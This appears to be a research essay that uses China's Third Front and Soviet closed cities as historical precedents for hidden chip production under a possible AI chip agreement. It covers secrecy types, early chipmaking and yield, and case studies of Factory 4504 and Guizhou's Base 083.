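# China's Third Front and the Soviet closed cities as precedents for hidden electronics production

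## Background: what was hidden, from whom, and how chips were made

If states agreed to limit the chips that train and run advanced AI, each would want to know whether another could make such chips in secret. Chips are made in fabs, factories that build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. No agreement yet requires states to report their fabs, so there are no past cases of an undeclared fab, meaning one that a state fails to report under such an agreement. But states have built other industry in secret, including electronics. The two largest attempts of the Cold War were China's Third Front and the Soviet closed cities. Under the Third Front, China put defence and heavy industry into its interior from 1964 to 1980. The Soviet Union ran its nuclear weapons programme from fenced cities that it left off maps, and from 1962 it concentrated chip research in Zelenograd, a new town near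 Moscow.

An agreement on chips is some way off. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) judges a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and sees more of an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this will work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that includes monitoring of chip production, and expects the supply chain to be hard to copy in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because they are too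 large and complex to build unnoticed, but expects this to change if an agreement ever has to cover much smaller amounts of computing power. Both are engineering judgements about something no state has attempted. The Cold War cases cannot settle whether these judgements are right, but they show what happened when two governments with great powers of compulsion tried to hide factories.

### Four kinds of secrecy

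A state can hide a plant's existence, its location, its function (what it makes) or its output (how much it makes and how well). It may succeed at one while failing at another.

The Soviet nuclear cities are the standard case of secrecy of existence. *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) describes them as towns absent from maps and unknown to the general public. The name of one of them is a small example of secrecy of location. The weapons laboratory founded near Arzamas in 1946 was first called Arzamas-60. The authorities soon changed this to Arzamas-16 because, according to *Soviet Closed Cities* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), the laboratory was 60 kilometres from Arzamas and they feared the number would reveal its location.

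Secrecy of function hides what a building is used for, but not the building itself. In 1987, a Soviet institute that designed copying machines for the civilian economy also had a small unit working on defence contracts. Its managers' report that year described at length how an enemy might work out the institute's true purpose. *The materiality of secrets* (Siddiqi, 2023) draws on this report, which Siddiqi found among published KGB papers. The article also gives an example of secrecy of output, in which the Soviet state restricted statistics on its own economy to a few people at the top.

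The same distinction applies to chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists three ways a state could make AI chips in secret. The state could declare a fab and its machines but under-report what they produce. It could put undeclared machines in a hidden room of a declared fab. Or it could run an undeclared fab and conceal either that the plant exists or, if the plant is visible, that it makes chips.

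A state also has to decide from whom to hide a programme. China treated the Third Front as top secret for decades, yet Naughton (2024) writes in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* that everybody in the country knew the general story, because nearly everyone had some experience of it. Newspapers had covered individual projects without naming the programme they belonged to. In 1982 Naughton, an American economist working in a university library in Wuhan, began copying each passing reference to the Third Front onto an index card. He left China with more than a hundred cards, enough for the first serious article on the programme as a whole. The absolute ban on mentioning it had lapsed shortly before, so his success is weak evidence of what an outsider could have learned in 1970.

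Soviet secrecy also placed a heavy burden on Soviet citizens, sometimes when there was nothing secret to protect. In 1954 an engineer at a rocket institute outside Moscow lost two copies of a report on a missile guidance test. A commission found that the report contained no secrets, but the search went on through the autumn and spread to at least three other institutes because the report was stamped secret. Siddiqi takes the episode as a sign that the system had come to guard documents more than information. It is also a reason not to treat strict rules as proof that concealment succeeded.

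### Three aims

Governments have hidden factories for different reasons, and accounts of secret industry often run them together.

The Third Front was meant to survive an air attack. Planners began in the south-west, when American forces in Vietnam looked like the main danger, and shifted to the north-west as the Soviet threat grew. They chose remote mountain sites for most of the plants and caves for a few, following an instruction to build close to mountains, dispersed and hidden. The plants needed to be hard to find and hard to hit, but the enemy could know they existed. That knowledge might even help. Naughton reports that the usual Chinese justification for the programme is partly that it signalled a resolve to fight a long war, which it could not have done in total secrecy.

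Keeping technology from rivals depends much more on guarding papers, machines and people than on hiding the plant's location. The managers of the copying-machine institute worried about intercepted letters to outside firms, spies on the staff and the emigration of Jewish employees to Israel. Western governments, in turn, tried to keep technology from communist states through CoCom, the committee that coordinated their export controls from 1949 to 1994. Semiconductors were among the controlled goods.

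Evading an agreement is the hardest of these aims. A state that has promised to declare every fab must hide the existence or function of an undeclared one for as long as it runs, possibly from people with a right to visit sites, question staff and read suppliers' records. A Third Front plant that appeared on a satellite photograph lost some of its protection but could otherwise carry on as before, whereas the same discovery would mean that an attempt to hide an undeclared fab had failed.

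The Third Front and the Soviet chip and nuclear cities are only partial precedents, because neither had this third aim. The Soviet biological weapons programme did, since it continued in nominally civilian institutes after the Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons, but it is a poor guide to chipmaking. The builders of the Third Front and the Soviet cities took less care to avoid leaving traces than an evader would, so cases where outsiders easily found a plant may exaggerate how hard hiding is. But they also faced no inspectors and could move workforces and machinery across a continent by decree, so an evader today might fail to keep the kinds of secrets they kept.

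### Degrees of closure in the Soviet Union

The phrase "closed city" covers several Soviet arrangements. In the strict sense it means a fenced city that maps omitted and that people could enter only by permit. By 1948 guards had cut one such city, Arzamas-16, off from the outside world, and the state erased its residents from the published census. Scientists there wrote their reports by hand, because the authorities did not trust typists, and used code words even for ordinary physics terms, such as "zero point" for a neutron. Russia now calls such a city a ZATO, short for closed administrative-territorial formation. The government acknowledged 42 in 2001, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Siddiqi gives 45 for 2009 and 38 for 2019, and attributes the changes to administrative definitions rather than physical changes in the towns.

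Other cities barred foreigners but let Soviet citizens come and go. These included Perm, which made artillery and aircraft engines, and Vladivostok, the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet. Such cities appeared on ordinary maps, and the state hid only what went on inside particular factories.

A post-box enterprise was a secret plant or institute that the public knew only by a postal number. It could stand among ordinary buildings and did not need a special city. The copying-machine institute was one, and Siddiqi gives its number as G-4602. Inside, a "first department" with a direct line to state security controlled the typing, copying and storage of secret papers. Instructions of 1948 required a secrecy department of this kind in every Soviet enterprise. Because of this rule, and because military-related institutions made up between a third and a half of the economy, such secrecy reached far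 more workplaces than the few dozen fenced cities did.

The most strictly closed sites were not necessarily the best hidden. A guarded perimeter around an unmapped town keeps visitors out but is easy to see from above, while a numbered institute in a large city is hard to pick out in overhead photographs. Writers often call Zelenograd a closed city also, but what we can learn from its history depends partly on which of these arrangements it had.

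### How a transistor and a chip were made

A transistor is a switch or amplifier in which a small electrical signal controls a larger current. It works because tiny amounts of impurity change how a semiconductor such as silicon or germanium conducts. Many early transistors were made of germanium, and workers made them by fusing beads of the metal indium onto the two faces of a thin germanium sliver. Each was a discrete device, packaged on its own, and a fairly modest workshop could make them by hand.

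Integrated circuits, or chips, carry many transistors on one piece of semiconductor. Manufacturers came to make them with a more exacting method, which engineers at Fairchild Semiconductor in California developed in 1959. It started with silicon refined until impurities fell to around one atom in a billion. Workers melted the silicon, dipped a small seed crystal into it and slowly drew out a single large crystal, which they sawed into wafers and polished. They then heated the wafers in a furnace to grow a thin layer of silicon dioxide, a kind of glass, on each one.

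Next came photolithography. An operator coated the wafer with a light-sensitive film, laid a patterned mask over it and shone ultraviolet light through the clear parts. Developer washed away part of the film, and acid removed the exposed oxide, leaving small windows of bare silicon. The wafer then went back into a furnace for diffusion, at about 1,000 degrees Celsius in a vapour containing boron or phosphorus. Atoms of these elements entered the silicon through the windows, while the oxide kept them out everywhere else. The plant repeated the cycle with further masks, each lined up with the previous pattern, to build up the layers of a transistor. A last round added aluminium wiring. The plant then either sawed the transistors apart for use as discrete components or left groups of them together as chips, with the aluminium joining each group into a circuit.

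Testers then touched fine probes to every chip on the wafer and marked the bad ones with ink. Workers sawed up the wafer, mounted the good chips in packages, attached hair-thin wires, sealed the packages and tested them again.

Dirt could spoil the product at almost any of these steps. The lines in an early integrated circuit were some ten micrometres wide or more, about a seventh of the width of a hair, and a speck of dust on the mask or the film could break one. Ordinary indoor air holds millions of particles above half a micrometre in each cubic metre. The filtered clean rooms that spread through the American industry in the 1960s could cut that to a few thousand. Chemical purity mattered as much, because traces of sodium from tap water or a fingertip can drift through the oxide and change how a transistor behaves. A chip plant therefore depended on other specialised plants for its silicon,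 acids, gases, light-sensitive film, masks, furnaces and test gear, and a weak supplier hundreds of kilometres away could ruin its wafers. Each supplier also knew something about the plant it served. The supply chain has since narrowed. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light.

### Yield

The share of chips that work is the yield. A simple model assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random and that one is enough to kill a chip. If A is the area of the chip and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area, then

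yield = e^(−A × D)

where e is about 2.718. Take a wafer 50 millimetres across, with room for about 400 chips, each 2 millimetres square. The area of a chip is 0.04 square centimetres. In a clean plant with 25 fatal defects per square centimetre, A × D is 1 and the yield is 37 per cent, or about 147 working chips. In a dirtier plant with 100 defects per square centimetre, A × D is 4, the yield drops below 2 per cent, and the same wafer gives 7. If processing a wafer costs $100, a good chip costs 68 cents in the first plant and about $14 in the second. (The figures are for illustration. Real defects tend to cluster, which makes actual yields somewhat better than the formula predicts.)

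Larger chips lower the yield, just as dirt does. If the clean plant switches to a chip 4 millimetres square, A × D rises to 4 there too, and a wafer with room for about 100 chips yields 2 good ones. Large AI chips such as the H100, designed by the American company Nvidia, measure about 8 square centimetres. At one fatal defect per 10 square centimetres, about 45 per cent of them are perfect, but at one per square centimetre, only about one in 3,000 is. Makers can rescue many imperfect chips by switching off the faulty parts, but a fab must still be extraordinarily clean for such chips to be worth attempting.

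Yield also makes output the hardest of the four secrets for an outsider to uncover. The two plants in the first example could process the same number of wafers, employ the same number of people and look identical from the air, while one made twenty times as many working chips as the other.

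## The Third Front: how China moved defence industry into the mountains

### Origins

In April 1964 officers of China's General Staff reported that most of the country's industry stood in fourteen large coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. They proposed studying how to guard against a sudden attack, but Mao Zedong wanted to start building. At planning meetings in May he divided China into three fronts: the coast, the provinces behind it, and the interior, where he wanted a base of heavy industry to which the country could retreat if it lost the other two. In June he added that each province should have its own small military-industrial base. These bases became known as the Small Third Front.

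Mao's colleagues were slow to agree. Deng Xiaoping, the head of state Liu Shaoqi and the chief planner Li Fuchun had been drafting a five-year plan around farming, consumer goods and the coast. They were still repairing the damage of the Great Leap Forward, the industrial drive of 1958 that had ended in a famine that killed some 30 million people. At first they offered only surveys and a few projects. They backed the full programme only in August, when the United States bombed North Vietnam after the Gulf of Tonkin incident.

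Historians disagree about how willingly China's other leaders backed the Third Front. The economist Barry Naughton's 1988 article *The Third Front* describes broad support among the leadership for a response to an outside threat. The historian Covell Meyskens, in *Mao's Third Front*, argues that Mao used the threat to overcome resistance. The order of events favours Meyskens, as does Mao's decision in January 1965 to hand the five-year plan to a new committee that excluded Liu, Deng and Li. In *中国の「三線建設」（II）*, the second part of a study of "Third Front construction", the Japanese economist Marukawa (丸川, 1993) doubts that war was close enough in 1964 to justify the haste. He points out that a programme that had to begin by laying railways could not have been ready for a war within a few years. It would have been cheaper to move arms plants into the hills around inland cities such as Taiyuan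 and Wuhan, which already had steelworks.

### Two waves

The first wave of construction ran from 1965 to 1968 and centred on the south-west. It included railways joining the capitals of Sichuan, Guizhou and Yunnan, a steel town at Panzhihua, coal mines at Liupanshui and a cluster of conventional weapons plants in the mountains around Chongqing. The government also moved nearly 400 existing enterprises inland from coastal cities. From late 1966 the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies inside the party, slowed the work and at its height nearly stopped the planning commission from functioning. Even so, a 1968 inspection by General Su Yu found that nearly 70 per cent of the 700-odd projects planned for 1965 to 1967 were at least partly built.

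The second wave followed the fighting between Chinese and Soviet troops on Zhenbao island in March 1969. By then the army had taken over much of the civil administration, and the defence minister, Lin Biao, was Mao's designated successor. Investment in military industry rose by 136 per cent in one year. Some critics objected that this would unbalance the economy, and Lin's circle replied that talk of balance would be nonsense once war came. New projects went mainly to the western parts of Hubei, Henan and Hunan. Lin's circle also saw electronics as the key to modern weapons and wanted each of ten regions to be able to equip its own forces. These two aims set off a nationwide rush to build electronics plants, many of which planners suspended from 1973.

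The haste was expensive. The state began building a very large steelworks beside an iron mine at Wuyang in Henan. Four years later it discovered that the ore contained uranium and could not be used, and only the rolling mill survived.

Lin died in a plane crash in September 1971 while fleeing the country, and the premier, Zhou Enlai, regained control of economic policy. President Nixon visited Beijing the following February. Military investment fell from 1972 onward and new projects stopped, but work on many existing ones continued until the end of the decade. Marukawa attributes this to the continuing Soviet threat and a leadership too divided to cancel anything. He dates the end of the second wave to 1971, when investment peaked, while other accounts date it to 1973. Spending cuts in 1979 and 1980 ended the programme.

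### The mountain siting rule

The Third Front is best known for the instruction to build "close to mountains, dispersed, hidden" (*kaoshan, fensan, yinbi*). A national meeting on relocation in August 1964 initially reserved this instruction for a few of the most advanced defence projects. It asked Third Front plants in general for "wide dispersal, small concentrations", meaning modest clusters spread over a large area.

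The meeting did not define those projects, and officials interpreted the rule as they liked. The managers of the Hongquan factory at Nanchuan gave up their first site because its gullies and cliffs were too hard to build on, and moved to flatter ground. But the planners of the Second Automobile Works, one of the largest Third Front projects, first picked a site in western Hunan, where their search team came to worry that the valleys were not steep enough. The works ended up at Shiyan, in the mountains of Hubei.

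In 1970 the draft of the next five-year plan formally extended the rule to all of industry. Particularly important plants were to put their key equipment in caves. The draft never became an official plan because Lin fell from power, but it guided investment for two years. In May 1972 the planning authorities told ministries to consider economics as well as war when choosing sites.

Third Front planners favoured mountains but still needed railways. *Industrialization from Scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2017) compares 73 prefectures (districts of around four million people) in the Third Front region, leaving out provincial capitals and other areas that were already urban. Steep terrain and closeness to a railway that existed or was under construction in 1962 predicted which prefectures received large plants. After accounting for these two factors, a prefecture's earlier wealth and industry made no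 clear difference. The flat Sichuan Basin had remarkably little manufacturing outside its two big cities.

The rule made single buildings harder to spot and hit, but an outsider with a relief map and a railway map might have guessed the general pattern. Managers knew that railways drew attention, so they often had the main line pass a plant at a distance, although that meant building extra roads and branch lines. Not every plant followed the rule. Naughton mentions two at Luzhou in Sichuan that stood on the ordinary outskirts of the city.

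### How a plant came into being: Factory 4504

Factory 4504, a Third Front plant, was to make specialised machinery for the electronics industry. The archive of Xiangyang, a city in Hubei, holds the minutes of the factory's site headquarters from 1969 to 1971. In *三线建设初期的工厂筹建* (on the founding of factories in the early Third Front), the historian Hu Yuehan (胡) used these minutes, other factory papers and interviews with former staff to follow the plant from the first order to the first product.

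On 28 November 1968, the Fourth Ministry of Machine Building, which ran China's electronics industry, ordered Factory 709 to set up the new plant in Hubei. Factory 709, at Caijiapo in Shaanxi province, became the parent factory and had to supply the new plant's staff, machines and know-how. A preparatory group started work in December.

A joint team from the ministry's construction bureau, a design institute, a geological company and the parent factory then surveyed several districts of Hubei. A foundry manager on the team told Hu how it ruled sites out. Yichang was a hill town that relied on river transport, which was awkward for a plant that would need large quantities of iron, coal and sand. A site on the plain near Yicheng was pleasant but had a big transformer station, which the team expected the enemy to bomb. A third site had caves with open ground in front of them, but it also had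 a reservoir, and the factory would flood if bombs broke the dam. The team chose a hill about 15 kilometres south-east of the county town of Nanzhang. In earlier centuries, villagers in that county had built hundreds of stone forts to shelter from rebellions.

The choice of site was also a political contest. Army representatives and political officers wanted the whole plant up in the mountains, while engineers and managers wanted it near a road junction or a market town. The head of construction told the provincial military command that 4504 was a plant of only ordinary secrecy and would do better a little closer to a railway or a road. The command's chief of staff rebuked him for having no sense of war readiness, since railways and roads were military targets, and he had to make a formal self-criticism. This account is his own recollection from 2013 and does not come from the minutes, but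 they record a smaller dispute of the same kind. In July 1970 the headquarters debated whether to run one canteen to save money or scatter the kitchens over the hillside in case of air raids, and decided on two canteens.

Another rule, that Third Front plants should not take farmland, conflicted with the first. The regional commander said that anyone who took farmland was no better than a landlord. The builders therefore cut the site out of the slope and moved buildings onto poorer ground, which spared a little over half a hectare of rice paddy. They tipped the spoil into nearby ponds, which left farmers without water for their fields.

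Factory 709 sent over 400 technicians, managers and workers, who covered a complete set of trades from lathe operators to planners and salesmen. The selectors wanted people who were politically sound and able to train apprentices. Some did not want to go. When one foreign-language graduate pleaded poor health, the political office answered with the well-known line that Chairman Mao could not sleep until the Third Front was built. Under finance ministry rules, the parent factory had to pay for the travel of staff and families and for dismantling, packing and shipping the machines. Sixty of the older workers had wives and children registered as villagers, so the new plant had to ask the county to settle them with a local production team.

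Peasants from surrounding communes, not skilled machinists, did most of the building. They were organised as militia and paid 1.05 yuan a day. They slept 26 to a room under leaking roofs, and according to the minutes some of them wept. When the county could not spare enough people, the factory arranged directly with a commune in another county for 200 more. It also put its new apprentices to work on the site. They were supposed to do three months of labour, but a recruit from Wuhan remembered doing six, hauling bricks and drilling blast holes. Meanwhile, a stock check found 90 tonnes of cement, 34 tonnes of steel and 75 cubic metres of timber missing.

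The factory began production before it had a workshop. In the spring of 1970, about a dozen people with three or four worn-out machines set out to build a wire-cutting machine, which cuts metal with an electrically charged wire, in time for the May holidays. They had no power hammer, so they forged one of the machine's main parts with sledgehammers through the night. This account comes from celebratory reports in which the factory had every reason to emphasise heroism, but the minutes confirm that equipment was short. When the ministry asked for 200 machines in 1971, managers pointed out that they had no milling machines and discussed offering 100 or 150.

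The plant formally opened in 1972, more than three years after the order. It moved from the hills to the city of Xiangyang early in the reform period and went bankrupt in 2005. By then it had been in the city for many years, so the mountain site can hardly explain the bankruptcy on its own.

Factory 4504 was a middling project that made machine tools. It needed no clean rooms, so a valley site would probably cause more trouble for a plant making transistors or chips. Even a project at this level left records with a ministry, a design institute, a parent factory in another province, two counties and several communes.

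### What the programme cost

Between 1964 and 1980 the state spent about 205 billion yuan, nearly 40 per cent of its capital construction budget, on more than 1,000 Third Front projects. (The figure of 20.5 billion in Meyskens's *The Third Front Campaign* looks like a misplaced decimal point, since industry in the Third Front provinces alone received 73.9 billion between 1966 and 1975.) Roughly 15 million people took part. According to Meyskens, about one million came from cities and the rest from the countryside. Railway building alone employed some 5.5 million, most of them rural militia.

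About a quarter of Third Front spending went to factories that made war materiel, and much of the rest went to railways, mines, power stations and steel. The total is therefore a poor estimate of the cost of concealment, since it covers a second industrial economy in which hiding was one requirement among several.

What China lost by it is harder to say. Naughton concluded in 1988 that the damage to development was more far-reaching than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution. Marukawa tried to put a number on the loss. He took industrial investment from 1966 to 1975 and divided it into the growth in annual output between 1965 and 1975, separately for heavy and light industry and for 11 Third Front provinces and the rest of China. The results, in yuan of extra yearly output for each yuan invested, were these:

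| | Heavy industry | Light industry |
|---|---|---|
| Third Front provinces | 0.445 | 3.507 |
| Rest of China | 1.179 | 5.409 |

Heavy industry in the Third Front provinces, his stand-in for the programme without its railways, absorbed 68.8 billion yuan and gave the worst return of the four. He then supposed that the state had spread this money over the other three. Weighted by their output in 1965, their average return was 3.43 yuan. The gain would have been

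68.8 billion × (3.43 − 0.445) ≈ 205 billion yuan

of extra output in 1975, or 64 per cent on top of what China actually produced. Put the other way round, the Third Front left industrial output nearly 40 per cent lower than it could have been.

This estimate is almost certainly too high. Marukawa assumes that returns stay the same however much money an industry receives, yet his alternative would have given light industry outside the Third Front more than four times the investment it actually received. Textile mills need cotton, and Chinese farms could not have quadrupled the supply. He also attributes all growth in output to new investment, including any that older plants achieved by hiring more workers. If the 68.8 billion had gone only to heavy industry in the rest of the country, the loss by his own ratios would have been about 14 per cent, which is still very large for a country as poor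 as China then was.

In the two five-year plans that covered the Third Front, only about 60 per cent of construction spending turned into usable plant, the lowest rate since 1949. A steelworks at Jiuquan in the north-west made 620,000 tonnes of pig iron in 1985 but only 5,900 tonnes of steel. The water at a bearing factory near Tianshui turned out to be contaminated, and lorries had to bring in drinking water from then on. Naughton adds that the programme took many of the best workers and machines in China and left them in places where they could produce little. Many plants, he writes, produced nothing, and many others made tiny batches that workers more or less assembled by hand.

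Meyskens (2015), in *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China*, objects that the government was preparing for war, not trying to maximise output. The lines it built raised the west's share of the national railway network from 19 to 35 per cent. The point about aims is fair, but the results were also poor in military terms for a long time. Builders finished only one major line before 1970, and more than half of the main lines did not open until after 1973, when the danger of war was receding.

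### Gains that lasted

The places that received the plants eventually benefited. Fan and Zou measured this by comparing prefectures within the Third Front region. Planners had chosen sites for their slopes and railways rather than their business prospects, so the economists could treat the distribution of plants as nearly random. As a second check, they used the dates of railway building. Places that got a line slightly too late for the programme had similar economies beforehand but received few plants.

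Both methods gave similar answers. For each additional percentage point of a prefecture's workers employed by Third Front plants in 1985, private manufacturers employed about two percentage points more in 2004. This is a big effect, since the average private share in these prefectures was only 2.7 per cent. Private firms there were also about 10 per cent more productive. Fan and Zou excluded former state factories that had simply changed hands. They found that more local villagers had moved into factory work, but saw no sign that the plants had drawn in migrants. New firms did best in industries that could use the same skills, suppliers or technology as the old plants.

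These gains are compatible with a heavy national loss. Fan and Zou ask whether a mountain prefecture with a plant did better than a similar one without, while Marukawa asks what the same money would have earned elsewhere. A factory that returns a third of what it would have earned near Shanghai still leaves its valley with machinists and engineers that the next valley lacks. Fan and Zou also tested whether the programme paid off nationally, which they reasoned it could have done if new industry had an especially strong effect in the poorest places. They found that the effect was about the same at every level of earlier development, and that firms in the region were much less productive than those elsewhere. They conclude that residents probably gained at the country's expense.

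Timing explains another apparent conflict, between the fall in relative incomes and the economic spillovers that Fan and Zou measured. In Marukawa's figures, income per head in Sichuan fell from 74 to 58 per cent of the national average between 1965 and 1975, and in Guizhou from 63 to 41 per cent. The spillovers came a generation later, after market reforms had let people who had learned a trade in a state plant start their own businesses.

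### Moving out of the mountains

By the early 1980s the government had a large stock of war plants and few orders for them. Defence spending was falling, and under the reforms each enterprise was responsible for its own losses. Surveys later in the decade found about 70 per cent of the equipment in Third Front military plants standing idle. The plants were becoming less useful even as a reserve, because unused machines rust, workers lose their skills without practice, and the more capable staff were leaving.

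The State Council, China's cabinet, set up an office in Chengdu to deal with the Third Front's legacy, and in August 1984 the premier, Zhao Ziyang, called a meeting at which 2 billion yuan was promised for the work. A survey of some 2,000 enterprises and institutes followed. Marukawa says it found 48 per cent to be sound, 45 per cent to be basically successful but unable to work at full capacity, and 7 per cent to be so badly sited that they had no future there. Meyskens cites a 1984 State Council report that also put the share worth developing at 48 per cent, but says that the other 52 per cent were abandoned. Marukawa's version fits better with what the government then did. Between 1986 and 1991 it moved, merged or converted to civilian products 121 units, roughly the 7 per cent with no future on their sites. A further round followed in the five-year plan for 1991 to 1995.

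Others left by their own efforts or with the help of a parent company. The Second Automobile Works, which had built few trucks in its scattered valleys, eventually moved to Wuhan and formed joint ventures with foreign carmakers there. Electronics firms from Guizhou opened offices in Shenzhen, the new export zone next to Hong Kong. Once the fear of war had passed, managers who had a choice wanted to be near customers, suppliers and good schools, as the construction chief at Factory 4504 had wanted from the start.

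### How secret it was

The government never announced the Third Front. Most recruits first heard of it when their workplace told them they were going. Officials checked each person's background beforehand and rejected anyone with foreign contacts or the wrong class origins, partly to keep out people who might talk. The *People's Daily* first printed the words "Third Front construction" on 13 January 1978, without explanation, near the end of an article about a man who had fought a fire at a cotton-processing plant.

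Meyskens thinks that most people, if asked at the time, could not have said what the Third Front was, and that those who knew would have pretended not to. Naughton, however, remembers that everybody knew the general story. They may both be right, because the name, total size and overall plan were well guarded, but people for miles around knew about individual plants. Neighbours of Factory 4504 may not have known what it made, but they knew where it was. By October 1970 it had almost 1,400 workers and dependants on its hillside. Local peasants had built it, its managers met commune leaders to ask for vegetables, and so many villagers came to its clinic that the factory asked the ministry for 40 more beds.

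The name "Third Front" was unknown outside China until the 1980s, according to the first part of Marukawa's study, *中国の「三線建設」（I）* (1993). This secrecy gave the programme limited protection, because American aircraft and satellites photographed the interior throughout these years, and a foreign analyst could find a new factory in a photograph without knowing the programme's name. China also had no way to hide 8,000 kilometres of new railway from them.

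China kept secret how little many of the plants produced, and to some extent it still does. Chinese television now celebrates the Third Front, and veterans attend the unveiling of statues. Yet Naughton finds that public accounts in China never discuss what the programme cost or how well it worked. A Chinese economist was franker in an article Naughton read in Wuhan in 1982, writing that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the programme.

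## Base 083: an electronics complex in the valleys of Guizhou

In 1965 Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province in the south-west, had so little electronics industry that a national yearbook published two decades later gave no figures for it. Wu Xi and Qian Wei (吴 and 潜, 2021) note this omission in *中国半导体工业技术体系的起步与成长（1949—1978）*, a history of China's early semiconductor industry. By the mid-1970s the province had about twenty electronics factories under the Fourth Ministry, which together made up Base 083. Most were in remote valleys, and all were known by code numbers.

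Much of what outsiders know about daily life there comes from Kendall's *Ordinary Life Within an Extraordinary Project* (2025), which draws on five summer visits between 2017 and 2024. Kendall spent much of that time chatting with retired workers in a housing estate on the edge of Guiyang, the provincial capital. He checked their memories against local gazetteers and newspapers, mainly from the 1980s and 1990s, when the Third Front was out of favour and there was little reason to glorify it.

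### The layout of the base

The headquarters were in Duyun, a small city in southern Guizhou, with nine factories around it. Ten more stood around Kaili, the capital of the neighbouring prefecture, and in the mid-1970s the base acquired another two near Zunyi. In an earlier blog post, Kendall counted eleven factories at Kaili. The extra one is probably Factory 4252, which was still under construction in the 1970s and became part of another plant in the early 1980s. The Kaili factories were typically 5 to 10 kilometres from Kaili, then a small town.

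Duyun and Kaili each had a hospital and a college for the base. Duyun also had research institutes, a storage depot, a communications station and a telephone exchange. Every factory added its own housing, canteen, clinic, nursery and shop. According to one retiree, people joked that his factory had everything except a crematorium. Workers watched films on a basketball court.

Kendall shows that these self-contained settlements, which Chinese documentaries present as unique to the Third Front, were normal Chinese work units, or *danwei*, in an extreme setting. City factories also housed and fed their workers, but they could get whatever else they needed from the city. The siting rule, which was supposed to make plants inconspicuous, put factories in valleys where they had no city to rely on, so each had to build a village around itself.

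Some builders ignored the rule. In the early 1970s they put the Long March Factory, number 4262, close to the centre of Kaili.

### Yongguang, from first recruits to first production

The Yongguang Factory, number 873, made semiconductors in Goat Horn Valley, near Kaili. The valley curves between the mountains like a pair of horns. One man who had moved there from Beijing called the place a mountain valley within a mountain valley. A single road led in from the highway and forked, with the workshops to the left and the housing to the right.

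The first recruits arrived in 1966. Kaili had no railway yet, so people from Beijing spent more than two days and nights on a train, got off at Duyun or a smaller station nearby, and crossed a mountain range on a narrow, sometimes icy road. One woman told Kendall that members of her group burst into tears when they saw the conditions in Guizhou and begged their leaders to send them back.

A local construction company did most of the building at Yongguang, although commemorative accounts often describe Third Front workers building their own factories. When the company could not keep up, the army sent a unit and the managers put their own staff to work as well. The retirees spoke with most sympathy about the soldiers, who worked extremely hard and rarely stayed on to benefit from the finished factory. Yongguang was running by 1970.

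Most factories in the base took three to four years to start up, although the government was in a hurry. Before installing any machines, builders had to bring in a road, water and electricity and cut level ground out of a hillside. One retiree remembered doing this with picks. The early Cultural Revolution disrupted the work between 1966 and 1969. Factory 4504 in Hubei needed no clean rooms but took about as long, which suggests that the terrain and the politics caused more of the delay than the difficulty of making semiconductors did.

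Training also took a long time, so even if the buildings had gone up faster, few people would have been ready to work in them. Many of the workers came from towns in Guizhou, and most of these had only a middle-school education. The factories sent them to other plants and schools under the Fourth Ministry, some for as long as three years. One promising Yongguang recruit went first to the Beijing Tube Factory and later to a university in Chengdu. A woman from the Nanfeng Factory, number 830, spent a year at its parent factory in Beijing.

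A retired worker from Yuguang, the factory one valley away, described an early workforce of about 600. About 300 were local recruits and 200 came from its two parent factories in Chengdu. The rest were graduates and demobilised soldiers. If Yuguang was typical, only about a third of the staff arrived with experience making electronic parts.

Conditions had improved a good deal by the mid-1970s. In 1975, Yongguang called on its workers for extra labour to lay 700 metres of cement road across the upper valley and shorten their walk from home.

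### What the parent factories gave up

The Beijing Tube Factory, number 774, was one of the large plants that China built with Soviet help in the 1950s. It made vacuum tubes, the glass devices that transistors later replaced. In 1957 it set up a semiconductor laboratory and used its experience of sealing tubes to make germanium diodes and transistors. In 1959 it grew a single crystal of germanium, which Wu and Qian describe as the first from any Chinese factory. In 1964 the Fourth Ministry chose it as the site of a partly mechanised line to make 3 million germanium transistors a year, the first such line that Chinese engineers had designed.

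The Third Front began to break up this factory at about the same time. The factory's first official task under the programme was to send some 800 workers and 300 machines, along with beds, tables and chairs, to a plant in the south-west that Kendall does not name. The move cost about 600,000 yuan, or 750 yuan per worker, a figure that almost certainly excludes the factory's lost production.

It then had to supply people for Yongguang, and Japanese equipment and more people for plants in Duyun and in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia in the north-west. Kendall, relying on a 2016 history of the company by Lu Feng, says these transfers devastated its young semiconductor business. The equipment may not have been much use at the new plants for some time. In the yearbook that Wu and Qian use, the entry for Ningxia's electronics industry is still blank in 1970, although that could also mean nobody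 had counted it.

Wu and Qian give a more favourable account of the Beijing plant, writing that it led the country in semiconductor output once the 1964 line was finished. They cite a history that the factory itself compiled in 1985. The two accounts could both be true, because a mechanised line can keep making simple germanium transistors after the engineers who would have developed the next product have left. Not everyone who left went to the mountains, since from 1968 the factory also lost technicians to a new chip plant in Beijing.

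The parent factories of the Guizhou plants were often recent creations themselves:

| New factory | Site | Who set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Guoguang (776) and Hongguang (773) | Chengdu | Helped by the Beijing Tube Factory |
| Yaguang (970) | Chengdu | Guoguang and a factory in Nanjing |
| Yuguang (771) | Valley near Kaili | Guoguang and Hongguang |
| Yongguang (873) | Valley near Kaili | Yaguang and the Beijing Tube Factory |

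The Beijing Tube Factory therefore contributed to Yongguang twice, once directly and once through the Chengdu plants it had helped to found. Having older plants help found new ones let a country with few semiconductor engineers start many plants quickly, but it left each plant with very few of those engineers. Wu and Qian write that the experienced staff could not look after both the old plants and the new ones. Factories cut off in the mountains had to find suppliers wherever they could, and many of their products were faulty.

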